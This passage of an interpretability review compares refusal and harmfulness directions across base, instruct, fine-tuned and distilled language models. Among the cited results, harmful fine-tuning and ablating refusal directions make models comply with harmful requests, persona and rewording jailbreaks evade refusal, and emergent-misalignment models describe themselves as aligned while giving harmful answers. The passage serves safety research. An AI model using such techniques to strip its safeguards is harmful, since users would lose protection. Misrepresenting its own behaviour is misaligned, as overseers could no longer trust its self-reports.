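A further problem is that the models may be about to do different things when the researchers read their activations. The main text of the paper says that each truthfulness prompt opened with four labeled examples, two true and two false. But an appendix says that the researchers learned the directions from statements without examples, and used the examples only for interventions. If the main text is right, all three models had the same task at the last token, which was to produce "TRUE" or "FALSE". If the appendix is right, the models read identical text but may not have had the same task.

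For a base model, the labels around a harmful request suggest a conversation, but the assistant in it might help, refuse or change the subject. Without any intervention, the base model refused 21% of the harmful test prompts, compared with 99% for the Tulu model and 98% for the instruct model. Activations near the end of a prompt partly reflect the coming answer. In the post-trained models, comparing AdvBench with Alpaca almost exactly compares requests the model refuses with requests it answers, while in the base model it mostly compares two kinds of request that the model doesn't refuse.

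A fairer test would put the same few examples of refused and answered requests before every prompt, so that the base model also had a clear task. If the cosine between the two models' directions then rose a lot, the base model must already have had a similar direction that ordinary prompts failed to bring out. The case for a new direction would be much stronger if the cosine stayed very low.

Such examples would also remove part of what the researchers wanted to study, since safety training is supposed to make a model refuse without them. The Llama result therefore supports the claim that base and post-trained models, each in its usual format, use different directions when handling harmful requests. It is weaker evidence that the base model lacks the instruct model's direction.

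### Separated activations and a low cosine

If the base model's difference vector is long enough, this result does not contradict Arditi and colleagues' finding that the base model's activations separate along the instruct model's refusal direction.

Suppose the difference between the base model's mean activations on harmful and harmless prompts is a vector of length 10, with a cosine of 0.2 with the chat model's refusal direction. The gap between the two means along the chat direction is then 10 × 0.2 = 2. If the standard deviation within each group is 0.5 along that direction, the means are four standard deviations apart, and a threshold halfway between them classifies about 98% of prompts correctly. Yet the chat direction accounts for only 4% of the squared length of the base model's vector.

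With the same length and spread, 95% accuracy requires a cosine of only about 0.16, almost exactly the value Reblitz-Richardson measured in OLMo-3. Clear separation is therefore very weak evidence that the two directions are close.

Accuracy depends as much on the spread of the activations as on the gap between the means. If the standard deviation in the example were 2 instead of 0.5, the means would be only one standard deviation apart, and accuracy would fall to about 69%. In OLMo-3's instruct version, activations vary unusually little along the refusal direction. If the base model's activations also vary little there, even a small gap between the means for harmful and harmless prompts will separate them well.

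The truthfulness probes are the same type of evidence as the experiment by Arditi and colleagues, but they run in the opposite direction, from the base model's direction to the descendant's activations. Their accuracy alone would not show that the two models' truthfulness directions are similar, but the high cosines between those directions do. The refusal directions also separate the activations, but without a high cosine between them.

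Disagreement remains about what safety training does. A very low cosine is evidence against the simplest account of inheritance, in which the base model's main harmful-versus-harmless direction becomes the refusal direction. But it is compatible with a weaker account, in which training amplifies a smaller component that the base model already had. In the example, the base model's difference vector has a component of length 2 along the chat direction. If training amplified that component until it dominated the difference vector, the cosine between the old and new vectors would be close to 0.2, even though training had added no new direction.

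### Looking for features that only the chat model has

A difference in means lumps together everything that distinguishes two sets of prompts, so it can't show whether post-training created any particular part of it. Crosscoders can in principle. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that learns one dictionary for two models at once. It reads both models' activations on the same text x, computes a single list of feature strengths f₁(x), f₂(x) and so on, and rebuilds each model's activation with that model's own vectors:

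h_base(x) ≈ Σ f_j(x) d_j,base + b_base

h_chat(x) ≈ Σ f_j(x) d_j,chat + b_chat

Each feature j has one pattern of activity but two directions, d_j,base and d_j,chat. If d_j,base has zero length, the feature contributes nothing to the base model's activations, which suggests that fine-tuning introduced it.

In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) trained a crosscoder with 1 million features on the middle layer of both Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The features fell into three groups according to the lengths of their two vectors: shared, specific to the base model, and specific to the fine-tuned model. Each model-specific group had between 4,000 and 5,000 features, less than 0.5% of the total, and most of these were hard to interpret. A follow-up note by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, *Insights on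 Crosscoder Model Diffing*, reports that features exclusive to one model tend to be active unusually often and to respond to several unrelated things.

The shared features are more relevant to cosines. For almost all of them, the vectors in the two models were closely aligned. For a few thousand, the correlation was very low or negative, and Lindsey and colleagues suspected that the fine-tuned model was using an old concept in a new way. Such a feature is active on the same text in both models but has a different direction in each. That would be a third possibility for refusal, besides an inherited direction and an entirely new concept. Lindsey and colleagues presented the work as preliminary and did not investigate these features further.

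### How shared features came to look new

The three neat groups turned out to be partly a product of the training method. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, traced the problem to the penalty that keeps the number of active features small. For each feature, this L1 penalty is

f_j(x) × (length of d_j,base + length of d_j,chat)

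One artefact, which they call complete shrinkage, affects concepts that are present in both models but weaker in the base. Suppose a concept contributes a vector of length 2 to the chat model's activation and one of length 0.4 to the base model's. Let the feature strength be 1, with a penalty of 1 for every unit of vector length. For a contribution of length c, training then chooses the length b that minimises

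(c − b)² + b

The minimum is at b = c − 0.5, or at zero if c is less than 0.5. In that case, the chat vector has length 1.5 and the base vector has length zero. The feature then looks exclusive to the chat model, and the concept's contribution to the base model becomes part of the reconstruction error.

The other artefact, latent decoupling, can affect concepts that are equally strong in both models. A crosscoder can represent such a concept with one shared feature that has a vector of length 1 for each model. At a feature strength of 1, the penalty is 1 + 1 = 2. It can also use two features that are always active together, one with a vector only in the chat model and one with a vector only in the base model. This gives the same penalty and an equally good reconstruction, so training can produce the pair instead. A researcher who looks only at the chat model's feature will then think the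 concept is new.

To detect both problems, Minder and colleagues looked for each apparently chat-only feature in the base model's activations. They scaled the feature's chat contribution to best fit the base activations, did the same for the chat activations, and divided the first scaling factor by the second. A ratio near 0 means the feature is absent from the base model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both models. They computed one ratio on the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct, to detect shrunken features, and another on the part it did reconstruct, to detect decoupled ones.

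They applied the method to the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its instruct version. An L1 crosscoder found 3,176 chat-only features, but most failed the test. The researchers then trained a second crosscoder with BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features across a batch of text and doesn't penalize vector length. Without that penalty, nothing shrinks a weak base vector to zero. A decoupled pair also counts as two features toward the fixed number, where a shared feature would count as one. This crosscoder found fewer chat-only features, but most of them were genuine. Chat models from the Llama 3 family gave similar results.

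A feature counted as "genuine" if its ratio was below 0.2 in the part that the crosscoder failed to rebuild and below 0.5 in the part that it rebuilt, so a genuine feature can still have a noticeable trace in the base model.

### Refusal among the chat-only features

Several of the surviving chat-only features concern refusal. One activates on requests for harmful instructions. Another activates on prejudiced content, and it responded strongly to a hostile remark about French people but not at all to a question about building a bomb. These features are the best evidence so far that chat training adds something specific to refusal. They would also help explain a low cosine between the base and chat models' difference vectors, since features with almost no counterpart in the base model would contribute only to the chat model's vector.

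Minder and colleagues also tested whether the chat-only features affect behaviour. They took the base model's activations, added the chat model's contribution for a chosen set of features, and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They then measured how far the output probabilities were from those of the unmodified chat model. They ranked 3,176 features from the BatchTopK crosscoder by how exclusive they were to the chat model. Over the first few tokens of a response, where a refusal usually becomes apparent, adding the more exclusive half reduced this distance by 50% relative to the base activations with no features added, compared with only 6% for the less exclusive half.

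However, the crosscoder's dictionary misses a lot. Adding every feature closed 78% of the distance for the first few tokens but only 59% over full responses, where the reconstruction error contained at least as much of the chat model's behaviour as the features did. That error could include something relevant to refusal, whether new or inherited.

About 40% of the chat-only features were active mainly on chat template tokens. When the researchers used the chat model's activations at those tokens and the base model's everywhere else, the output came at least as close to the chat model's as it did with the more exclusive half of the features. Much of what chat training adds therefore appears at the tokens where researchers usually extract a refusal direction. This makes the low cosine in Llama less surprising but harder to interpret. A base model may represent harm at the tokens of the request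 but not carry that information forward to a template token it was not trained to use. A crosscoder could then classify "harmful request, at the template token" as a new feature, even if the base model already represents harmful requests.

Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a feature that chat training created from an old one that has become active on different text. A crosscoder identifies a feature by its pattern of activity, so a base-model direction that becomes active on new prompts may need a second entry in the dictionary. Galichin and colleagues argue that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features are active. The chat-only refusal features are compatible with both this account and a new direction.

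### Later crosscoders

The L1 penalty made shared features look new, but crosscoders also have a bias that hides new ones. They are trained to rebuild both models' activations, so a feature that helps with both reduces the error more than a feature that helps with one. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, tested the effect of this bias on artificial data in which they knew which concepts were exclusive to one model. Every crosscoder design they tried learned the exclusive concepts later in training than the shared ones. They therefore reserved part of the dictionary for each model by fixing those features' vectors at zero in the other model. This version recovered more of the exclusive concepts but generally also produced more false positives.

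They then compared separately trained models, such as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, and found a feature in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that controls whether the model refuses to reproduce copyrighted text. Because these models have no common ancestor, the results don't show what post-training adds to a base model, but they do show that the count of chat-only features depends heavily on how the researcher sets up the dictionary and can be too high or too low.

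Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, focus on small changes, which ordinary crosscoders miss most easily. They fine-tuned models on narrow data or used models that others had trained that way, including some that misbehave broadly after training on a narrow set of bad examples. Their crosscoder is trained to reconstruct a model's activations before and after fine-tuning, and also to predict the difference between them using only non-shared features. In one of the misbehaving models, a feature it identified was most active on apologies, statements of inability and appeals to ethical standards. Several of the starting checkpoints were instruct models, so a feature like this may reflect a change in an existing refusal mechanism.

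Kassem and colleagues also test the ambiguity that Minder and colleagues left open. After finding a direction by comparing the two models, they add it to the starting checkpoint and subtract it, to see whether that checkpoint already had the behaviour in latent form. They cite earlier work on this kind of misbehaviour, in which the controlling directions existed before fine-tuning but became reliably active only afterwards. The equivalent test for refusal would be to steer a base model with a feature that appears only in its chat version. If the base model began to refuse, its later layers must already have been able to turn that direction into a refusal, and chat training probably added the step that activates it.

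## The case that harm recognition persists while refusal changes

Base models can distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, yet their refusal directions may have very little in common with those of their instruct models. Both findings make sense if recognising harm and deciding to refuse are separate processes. On this view, the model learns to recognise harm in pretraining and keeps that ability through later training, and post-training adds a link from recognition to refusal that is easy to alter.

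Comparing harmful prompts with harmless ones usually can't show whether harm recognition persists when refusal changes. An instruct model refuses most harmful prompts and answers most harmless ones, so the comparison mixes harmfulness with refusal.

### Two positions in the prompt

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tried to separate harmfulness from refusal by reading activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the chat template, just before the model starts its answer. Attention makes the whole request available at both tokens.

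In an initial test, removing the template tokens after the request reduced refusals of AdvBench requests from 100% to 85% in Llama-2-7B-Chat, from 96% to 59% in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 98% to 81% in Qwen2-7B-Instruct. The unfamiliar prompt format might itself have caused the drop, so this result was only a reason to investigate further.

The main test used requests on which harmfulness and refusal come apart. Some were harmful requests that the model answered. Others were harmless requests that it refused, taken from XSTest, a collection of innocent questions with alarming words (one asks how to "strangle options", which is a trading strategy). For each layer and position, the researchers averaged the activations on refused harmful requests and on answered harmless ones. They then scored each test activation h by which average it was closer to:

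s = cos(h, mean of refused harmful) − cos(h, mean of answered harmless)

The average scores had opposite signs at the two positions:

| | Last token of the request | Last token of the template |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request that the model answered | Closer to refused harmful | Closer to answered harmless |
| Harmless request that the model refused | Closer to answered harmless | Closer to refused harmful |

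Activations at the end of the request group mainly by whether the request is harmful, while those at the end of the template group mainly by whether the model is about to refuse. In Llama 2, the grouping by refusal appears only in later layers.

Individual requests don't always follow these averages. Zhao and colleagues also used the score at the end of the request as a detector, labelling a request harmful if its average score across layers was positive. The detector correctly labelled between 79% and 100% of the refused harmless requests, depending on the model. For harmful requests that the model had answered, it was right 94% of the time in Llama 2 but only 59% in Llama 3 and 55% in Qwen2. Llama 3 and Qwen2 may have answered many of these requests because they didn't recognise them as harmful, although a cut-off other than zero might make the detector more accurate.

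### A question that separates the two directions

The researchers computed both directions by comparing refused harmful requests with answered harmless ones. They took the harmfulness direction from activations at the end of the request and the refusal direction from activations at the end of the template. In Llama 2, the average cosine between the two was about 0.1, which shows that the same comparison gives different directions at the two positions. Other evidence is needed to establish what each direction represents, because the researchers used requests that separate harm from refusal (harmful ones the model answers and harmless ones it refuses) only as test cases.

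That evidence comes from steering, where adding either direction can make a model refuse harmless requests. With each direction added at its best layer, Llama 3 refused 94% of these requests for the harmfulness direction and 100% for the refusal direction. The harmfulness direction worked much less well in the other two models. Refusals alone can't distinguish the directions, so Zhao and colleagues asked after each request whether the prompt could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. Judging a request harmful leads to "Certainly", while a tendency to refuse should favour "No".

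Adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests changed many answers from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left most answers at "No". For harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction produced "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not.

This is good evidence that the two directions have different effects, but the researchers didn't apply them in the same way. They added the harmfulness direction only to tokens before the question. The refusal direction had almost no effect there, so they added it to every input token, including those just before the answer, where it could favour "No" directly. In a fairer supplementary experiment, they took harmful-versus-harmless directions from several positions and applied all of them before the question. The direction from the end of the request changed the most answers in both Qwen2 and Llama 3.

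### The separation depends on the layer

*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured the cosine between the harmfulness and refusal directions at every layer, using 300 harmful prompts from AdvBench and 300 harmless ones from UltraChat. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, the cosine peaks near layer 12, where the directions are closely aligned. It drops through layers 20 to 28, and the directions are nearly perpendicular at layer 27. A researcher could therefore find one direction or two in the same model, depending on which layer they examine.

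Du and colleagues found a very low cosine between directions from Llama-3.1-8B and its instruct model, but they read the two models at different token positions. They may therefore have compared a harmfulness direction in the base model with a refusal direction in the instruct model, which would seem to explain the low value. However, they worked at layer 11, close to where the instruct model's own harmfulness and refusal directions are most alike, which weakens this explanation.

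Suppose the instruct model's harmfulness and refusal directions have a cosine of 0.8 at that layer (37 degrees apart), and the base model's harmfulness direction has a cosine of 0.1 with the instruct model's refusal direction (84 degrees apart). The two models' harmfulness directions must then be at least 47 degrees apart, a cosine of at most 0.68. If these figures are roughly right, the harmfulness direction changed too, and the difference in token position can't fully explain the result. This inference is rough because the two studies used different harmless prompts and adjacent layers, but it counts against the view that only refusal changes.

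The depth profile does not generalise well. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the cosine stays between 0.05 and 0.17 across most of the network, with no strong peak in the middle, then rises sharply at the last layer. Chua and colleagues also compared instruct models from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Phi and Gemma families. Llama and Gemma had the clearest separation between harmfulness and refusal directions in the prompt, while Mistral and Qwen had more overlap.

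A second pair of directions, taken from activations during the model's answer, reportedly separates in all five families. But this comparison used layers chosen with a score that rewards separation, so it shows only that each model has some layer where the directions separate, not that they generally do.

The second pair does have one advantage, because its refusal direction holds the request fixed:

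harmfulness = mean of harmful answers − mean of benign answers

refusal = mean of refusals of harmful requests − mean of harmful answers to them

If the three means were unrelated and equal in length, the cosine between the two directions would be −0.5 rather than zero, because the mean of harmful answers is added in one formula and subtracted in the other. The measured cosines are all positive, at 0.45 (layer 12) and 0.27 (layer 27) in Llama and 0.42 and 0.69 in Qwen. The two directions are different, but the positive cosines mean that refusals score even higher than harmful answers on whatever the harmfulness direction measures.

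Jailbreaks also show harmfulness and refusal varying separately. At layer 27 of the Llama model, successful prompts that assign the model a persona had high projections on the harmfulness direction and low ones on the refusal direction, which is consistent with the model recognising harm without refusing. Prompts that reword a harmful request until it succeeds had low projections on the harmfulness direction and high ones on the refusal direction. The model still answered them, so a high projection on the refusal direction doesn't guarantee a refusal.

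HARC is also a training method, designed to make harmful requests activate both directions together. It raised the cosine similarity between them in the layers it targeted, so further training can strengthen the link between recognising harm and refusing. But the method has to recompute both directions every 200 training steps, because the starting checkpoint's directions gradually stop matching the model. Even training meant to strengthen safety apparently moves the harmfulness direction.

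### Harmful fine-tuning

If recognition persists while refusal changes, training a model to comply with harmful requests should damage refusal but leave the harmfulness direction mostly intact. Zhao and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning a model on 50 to 400 examples of compliance. The model began to answer harmful requests it had not seen in training, but the average harmfulness score at the end of those requests hardly changed.

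The refusal direction also survived fine-tuning. The researchers computed a new direction at the end of the template, pointing from harmless requests to harmful ones that the model now answered. Adding it to harmless requests still caused high rates of refusal, though the effect weakened slightly with more training. The model now answered both groups, so the difference between them should have had little to do with refusal if activations at this position reflected only the coming answer. The model may have stopped refusing harmful requests because fine-tuning made them activate the refusal direction less strongly, or because it weakened the direction's influence on the answer.

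In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) report a larger change in models used for writing code. They fine-tuned three instruct models on 300 harmful examples and trained linear classifiers to distinguish harmful from benign cybersecurity requests, using activations at the final prompt token. In late layers, the classifiers' AUC (the probability of ranking a random harmful request above a random benign one) was above 0.97 both before and after fine-tuning. Yet the fine-tuned models complied with 97% to 98% of the harmful requests in one test set.

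Harmfulness was still easy to read from the activations, but Tian and colleagues trained a new classifier for each checkpoint, so the AUC doesn't show that the old direction still worked. They also measured how far the harmfulness direction had turned in five models. The average angle was 54 degrees (cosine 0.58), so the old direction accounts for only about a third of the new one's squared length. The angle was 69 degrees (cosine 0.36) in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 72 degrees (cosine 0.31) in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

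They then repeated the harmful fine-tuning with SafeHold, a defence that trains the model on complete refusals and keeps its first-token probabilities close to those of the starting checkpoint. The average angle fell to 20 degrees, a cosine of 0.94, although nothing in the defence directly limits the angle. Protecting refusal behaviour also kept the harmfulness direction closer to where it started, which would be surprising if the two were independent.

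These results can be reconciled with the view if the harmfulness direction comes from the final prompt token, as the classifiers' activations do. According to Zhao and colleagues, a direction from that token is largely a refusal direction, so the view predicts that it would rotate. But the same token still carried enough information to separate harmful from benign requests almost perfectly when the models refused hardly any of them, so it would be wrong to call it simply the refusal position.

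Tian and colleagues also followed individual neurons that had helped to identify harmful requests in the original models. After harmful fine-tuning, 44% to 55% of these neurons were less active. Tian and colleagues interpret this as widespread suppression, but about half would become less active even if the changes had no consistent direction. The result is consistent with models continuing to recognise harm, but it provides little evidence about which representation they use.

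### Harmful requests and harmful behaviour

Emergent misalignment is the broad misbehaviour that can follow narrow fine-tuning. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct separately on six datasets: insecure code and bad medical, financial, sports, legal and security advice. These six sibling models give 15 pairs to compare.

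For each model, the researchers computed what they call a harmful behaviour direction. They asked the model 350 questions about stereotypes, dangerous advice and sensitive social topics, and another language model rated each answer's harmfulness from 1 to 5. The direction is the mean activation during answers rated 3 or higher minus the mean during the rest. It compares the model's own answers, whereas the harmfulness directions discussed so far compare users' requests. A model could keep the same representation of dangerous requests while changing how it represents its own bad advice, or the reverse.

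The cosine similarity between the legal and security models' directions, averaged over layers, was 0.81. It ranged from 0.65 to 0.81 among the medical, financial and sports models, and from 0.70 to 0.72 between the medical model and the legal and security models. Classifiers trained on one model's activations also performed better than chance on the activations of every other model.

These high values don't show that the siblings inherited the direction. If each model's direction had a cosine of 0.9 with the starting checkpoint's, the expected cosine between siblings would be 0.81, but similar training could produce the same number. The legal and security datasets come from one earlier study, and the medical, financial and sports datasets come from another, so some of the similarity may reflect how each study's examples were written. All six models also answered the same questions, so if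 some topics tend to draw worse answers, every direction will contain a shared component for topic. Comparing the models with the starting checkpoint would help separate these explanations, but the 15 pairs include only the fine-tuned models.

Weckauff and colleagues also computed a direction for whether a model describes itself as misaligned. In every model, it was nearly perpendicular to the direction for harmful behaviour, and three of the six models described themselves as aligned while giving harmful answers. Models can evidently represent their behaviour separately from their description of it, which makes it more plausible that they also represent harmfulness and refusal separately. But this result is not evidence about what persists when a base model becomes an instruct model.

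### Measuring both directions in both models

To test the view fully, researchers would have to compare harmfulness directions across two versions of a model and do the same for refusal directions. These four studies each measure only part of this:

| Study | Harmfulness | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Score on activations before and after harmful fine-tuning | Effect of adding a direction from the fine-tuned model |
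| Chua and colleagues | Cosine with the same model's refusal direction | Cosine with the same model's harmfulness direction |
| Tian and colleagues | Angle between the directions before and after harmful fine-tuning | Probability that the answer opens with a refusal |
| Weckauff and colleagues | Cosine between siblings' directions for harmful answers | Not measured |

The closest to a full comparison is Reblitz-Richardson's work on OLMo-3. Post-training changed the moral subspace (a cosine of about 0.76) much less than the refusal direction (0.155), as this view predicts. However, moral content is not the same as the harmfulness of a request. The moral subspace is also three-dimensional, which gives it more ways to overlap than a single direction has, so the two numbers are not directly comparable.

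A better test would use contrasts that change one thing at a time, in both the base and the instruct model. The harmfulness direction would come from comparing harmful and harmless requests that the model answers, and the refusal direction from comparing harmful requests that it refuses with ones that it answers. If recognition persists while refusal changes, the harmfulness directions should be nearly as similar across the two models as their truthfulness directions, and the refusal directions should be much less similar. It would count against this view if the harmfulness directions were no more similar than the refusal directions, or if both pairs were very similar, since refusal would not then have changed much either.

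In a second test, researchers could steer the instruct model by adding the base model's harmfulness direction to its activations while it answers whether a request could cause harm, then repeat the test with the instruct model's own direction. If only the instruct model's own direction changed the answers, the instruct model would not be using the base model's representation of harm to judge requests.

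Some base models, such as those that Kissane and colleagues tested, refuse enough harmful requests to make these contrasts possible. It is harder to find harmful requests that instruct models answer. They answer few plainly harmful ones, and the harmful requests they do answer tend to be milder or less obvious. Using the same requests for both models would therefore leave few examples, but using different requests could lower the cosine similarity even if neither direction had changed.

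## What distillation does to refusal and harmfulness directions

Distillation data often has nothing to do with safety, but if the student starts as an instruct model, distillation could still weaken its refusals or change its refusal direction.

### Logit distillation on harmless data

Budathoki and colleagues used logit distillation to train three instruct models, Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B, on Dolly, a collection of ordinary instructions and answers. Each student trained on 11,435 examples for eight epochs in batches of 64, which comes to about 1,400 updates.

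The researchers trained every student once with prompts in its own chat template and once with prompts in a plain format, which has headings for the instruction and the response but no control tokens. They measured all the students in the chat template. For the refusal direction, they contrasted harmful prompts from the benchmark SORRY-Bench with prompts from Dolly. The last two columns of the table give the percentage of harmful requests each model answered on two benchmarks.

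| Model | Cosine with starting checkpoint | Projection gap | SORRY-Bench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, starting checkpoint | – | 368.8 | 16.0% | 11.6% |
| Gemma, chat template | 0.53 | 175.6 | 51.4% | 19.6% |
| Gemma, plain format | 0.99 | 355.8 | 19.2% | 14.3% |
| Llama, starting checkpoint | – | 20.4 | 26.7% | 12.2% |
| Llama, chat template | 0.75 | 18.5 | 30.9% | 39.8% |
| Llama, plain format | 0.97 | 20.9 | 27.4% | 29.8% |
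| Qwen, starting checkpoint | – | 118.5 | 36.3% | 17.7% |
| Qwen, chat template | 0.54 | 83.2 | 41.0% | 30.8% |
| Qwen, plain format | 0.99 | 110.7 | 34.9% | 17.8% |

After distillation in the chat template, the old direction accounts for 28% of the new one's squared length in Gemma, 29% in Qwen and 56% in Llama, compared with at least 94% after distillation in the plain format. The chat-template rotation in Gemma and Qwen is surprisingly large for harmless data, since it slightly exceeds the average that Tian and colleagues found after harmful fine-tuning of other models.

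Budathoki and colleagues conclude that distilling in the chat template damages the student's representation of refusal and that the plain format largely preserves it. They suspect that models learn to associate refusal with the tokens marking user and assistant turns, and that training on harmless answers after those tokens weakens the association.

Learning from a teacher may not be the main cause. Gemma fine-tuned without a teacher, on the same data and in the chat template, answered 53.2% of SORRY-Bench requests, slightly more than the distilled student. In Llama, the teacher may have made the problem worse, since fine-tuning without one raised the HarmBench figure to only 22.5%. The researchers give no cosines for models trained without a teacher, so any further training in the chat template could cause the rotation.

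### Harmless prompts from the training data

The harmless half of the comparison came from Dolly, the same collection that the students had trained on. A difference-in-means direction changes when either of its two averages moves:

change in r = change in harmful mean − change in harmless mean

In the toy model, the harmful mean is (4, 2, 3) and the harmless mean is (2, 1, 1), so their difference r is (2, 1, 2). Suppose training moves the harmless mean to (2, 0, 4) but doesn't change how the model processes harmful prompts. The new difference vector is (2, 2, −1). It still has length 3, but its cosine with the old vector is only 0.44.

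Distillation in the chat template may well have moved the Dolly average more than the SORRY-Bench average, because it trained the students on the same Dolly text. The plain-format students saw the same questions with different tokens around them, so their activations on the chat versions may have moved much less. Familiarity with the training text could therefore help explain both the low cosines and the high ones. Researchers could test this by using harmless prompts from another dataset, such as Alpaca, or by reporting how far each average moved.

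The chat-trained students also answered more harmful requests, so familiarity can't explain everything. But the size of that increase does not track the cosine. Gemma and Qwen had almost the same cosine, but the SORRY-Bench figure rose by 35 percentage points in Gemma and only 5 in Qwen.

A small experiment suggests that the new directions still affect refusal. On 40 harmful prompts, removing the chat-trained student's own direction raised the share of harmful answers from 25% to 62.5% in Gemma and from 20% to 55% in Qwen. A direction can therefore rotate to a cosine of 0.53 and still influence whether the model refuses. In Llama the share fell from 35% to 20%, but nine of the 40 answers had become repetitive or off-topic, so this isn't evidence of stronger refusal.

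The researchers also added the starting checkpoint's direction to the three plain-format students, and all three then gave fewer harmful answers. This test reveals little about persistence, because those students' own directions were nearly identical to the checkpoint's. Adding the checkpoint's direction to the chat-trained students would have been more informative.

### Measuring in only one format

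The plain-format students were distilled without the chat template, but every cosine was computed from prompts that use it. Their high cosines could mean that plain-format training preserves refusal, or that it hardly affects how a model processes chat-template prompts.

Their performance on ordinary tasks partly supports the second explanation. Budathoki and colleagues measured it with ROUGE-L, which scores the overlap between a model's answer and a reference answer, again using the chat template. Distillation in that template raised Gemma's average score from 22.4 to 30.2, while plain-format distillation raised it only to 23.6. Qwen's scores were similar. In Llama, plain-format distillation produced about half the gain that chat-template distillation did, and Llama also had the lowest of the three plain-format cosines.

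When tested without the chat template, the plain-format students answered more SORRY-Bench requests than their starting checkpoints did in the same format: 50.6% against 35.2% in Llama, 41.0% against 19.9% in Gemma and 57.7% against 44.9% in Qwen. On HarmBench, the share answered also rose in Gemma and Qwen but fell slightly in Llama. Plain-format distillation therefore weakened refusal, mostly in the format that the students had trained on. A cosine of 0.99 in the chat template shows only that the direction barely changed in that template.

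The chat-trained students answered more harmful requests in both formats, so the effect is asymmetrical. Training in the chat template may change something the model uses more widely, but testing this would require measuring the directions in both formats.

Budathoki and colleagues argue that learning less does not explain why the plain-format students stayed safer. The Llama student distilled in the plain format had a lower ROUGE-L score than the Llama model fine-tuned in the chat template without a teacher, yet it answered more HarmBench requests (29.8% against 22.5%). This student could also be an example of refusal failing while the refusal direction survives. Its cosine was 0.97 and its projection gap grew slightly, but the share of HarmBench requests it answered more than doubled.

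However, the 29.8% figure doesn't fit the neighbouring results. Two other versions of the distillation loss, also in the plain format, gave 12.6% and 12.5%. The plain-format student itself answered only 17.5% when the researchers removed the tokens that mark the start of the text and the ends of turns. Without a second training run, the result is too uncertain to support either argument.

### Which direction the gap follows

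The projection gaps are also ambiguous, because the paper's formula does not match the caption of the results table. The formula projects each student's activations onto that student's own refusal direction, so the gap is the length of the student's difference vector. According to the caption, the activations are projected onto the starting checkpoint's direction, so the gap is that length times the cosine between the two directions.

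The two definitions lead to different conclusions about the chat-trained students. The table below shows the values under both definitions, as percentages of the starting checkpoint's gap. I calculated them assuming that each cosine and gap come from the same layer, though the published results don't specify which layer.

| | Length of new difference vector, by the formula | Gap along old direction, by the formula | Length of new difference vector, by the caption | Gap along old direction, by the caption |
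|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 48% | 25% | 90% | 48% |
| Llama | 91% | 68% | 121% | 91% |
| Qwen | 70% | 38% | 130% | 70% |

The formula implies that distillation brought harmful and harmless prompts closer together in all three models, while the caption implies that it moved them further apart in Llama and Qwen, although along a different direction. The gap along the old direction shrinks in every case, so that direction became less useful for separating the average harmful prompt from the average harmless one. It remains unclear whether the student as a whole distinguishes the two groups less well.

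Budathoki and colleagues don't report how widely the activations scatter around each mean, so the size of the gap doesn't show how well the groups separate. A gap of 175.6 in Gemma, for example, could separate them perfectly or hardly at all.

### Adding reasoning to the training data

Chain-of-thought distillation changes the student's behaviour more, because the student learns to write out its reasoning before it answers. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compares three ways of training each of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B: on ordinary answers, on answers preceded by reasoning, and with ORPO, which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers to the same prompt.

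GPT-4o wrote the reasoning, which explains why each request is safe or harmful. The students were therefore trained to reason about safety, unlike students distilled on mathematics or general reasoning. Both kinds of fine-tuning used a training set of 16,000 harmless prompts from Alpaca and 4,000 prompts from the safety dataset BeaverTails.

Nguyen and colleagues then computed refusal directions from 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. In all three families, each version's direction differed from the starting model's and from those of the other two versions. The directions from ordinary fine-tuning and ORPO were more similar to each other than either was to the reasoning version's. The researchers conclude that training on reasoning creates a distinct pathway for refusal.

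They plot the cosines layer by layer but give figures in the text for only one comparison. In Gemma's late layers, the cosine between the directions from ordinary fine-tuning and ORPO fell from 0.8 to 0.72. If these two directions had only the base direction in common, and each had moved equally far from it, each would have a cosine of about 0.85 to 0.89 with the base. Lower values would suggest that both training runs had shifted the direction in similar ways, which is plausible because both used prompts from BeaverTails.

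ORPO needs paired answers, so its training set was different, with 11,179 prompts matched to the original BeaverTails data. This design flaw can't easily explain why the reasoning version differs from the other two. The ordinary and reasoning fine-tuned versions were trained on the same prompts, yet their directions were less similar than those of the ordinary and ORPO versions, which were trained on different prompts.

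Random variation between training runs is harder to exclude. Resampling the test prompts changed most of the directions very little, but every training run used the same random seed, so the results don't show how similar two models trained on the same objective with different seeds would be. The consistent ordering across three families makes chance a less likely explanation.

The Qwen comparison probably does not start from a base model. Nguyen and colleagues call Qwen3-8B a base model in the main text, but in an appendix they call it a reasoning model and say they had to switch its thinking mode on for one version and off for the other two. Yamaguchi and colleagues use the same name for a model that its developers had already distilled from a much larger Qwen3 model.

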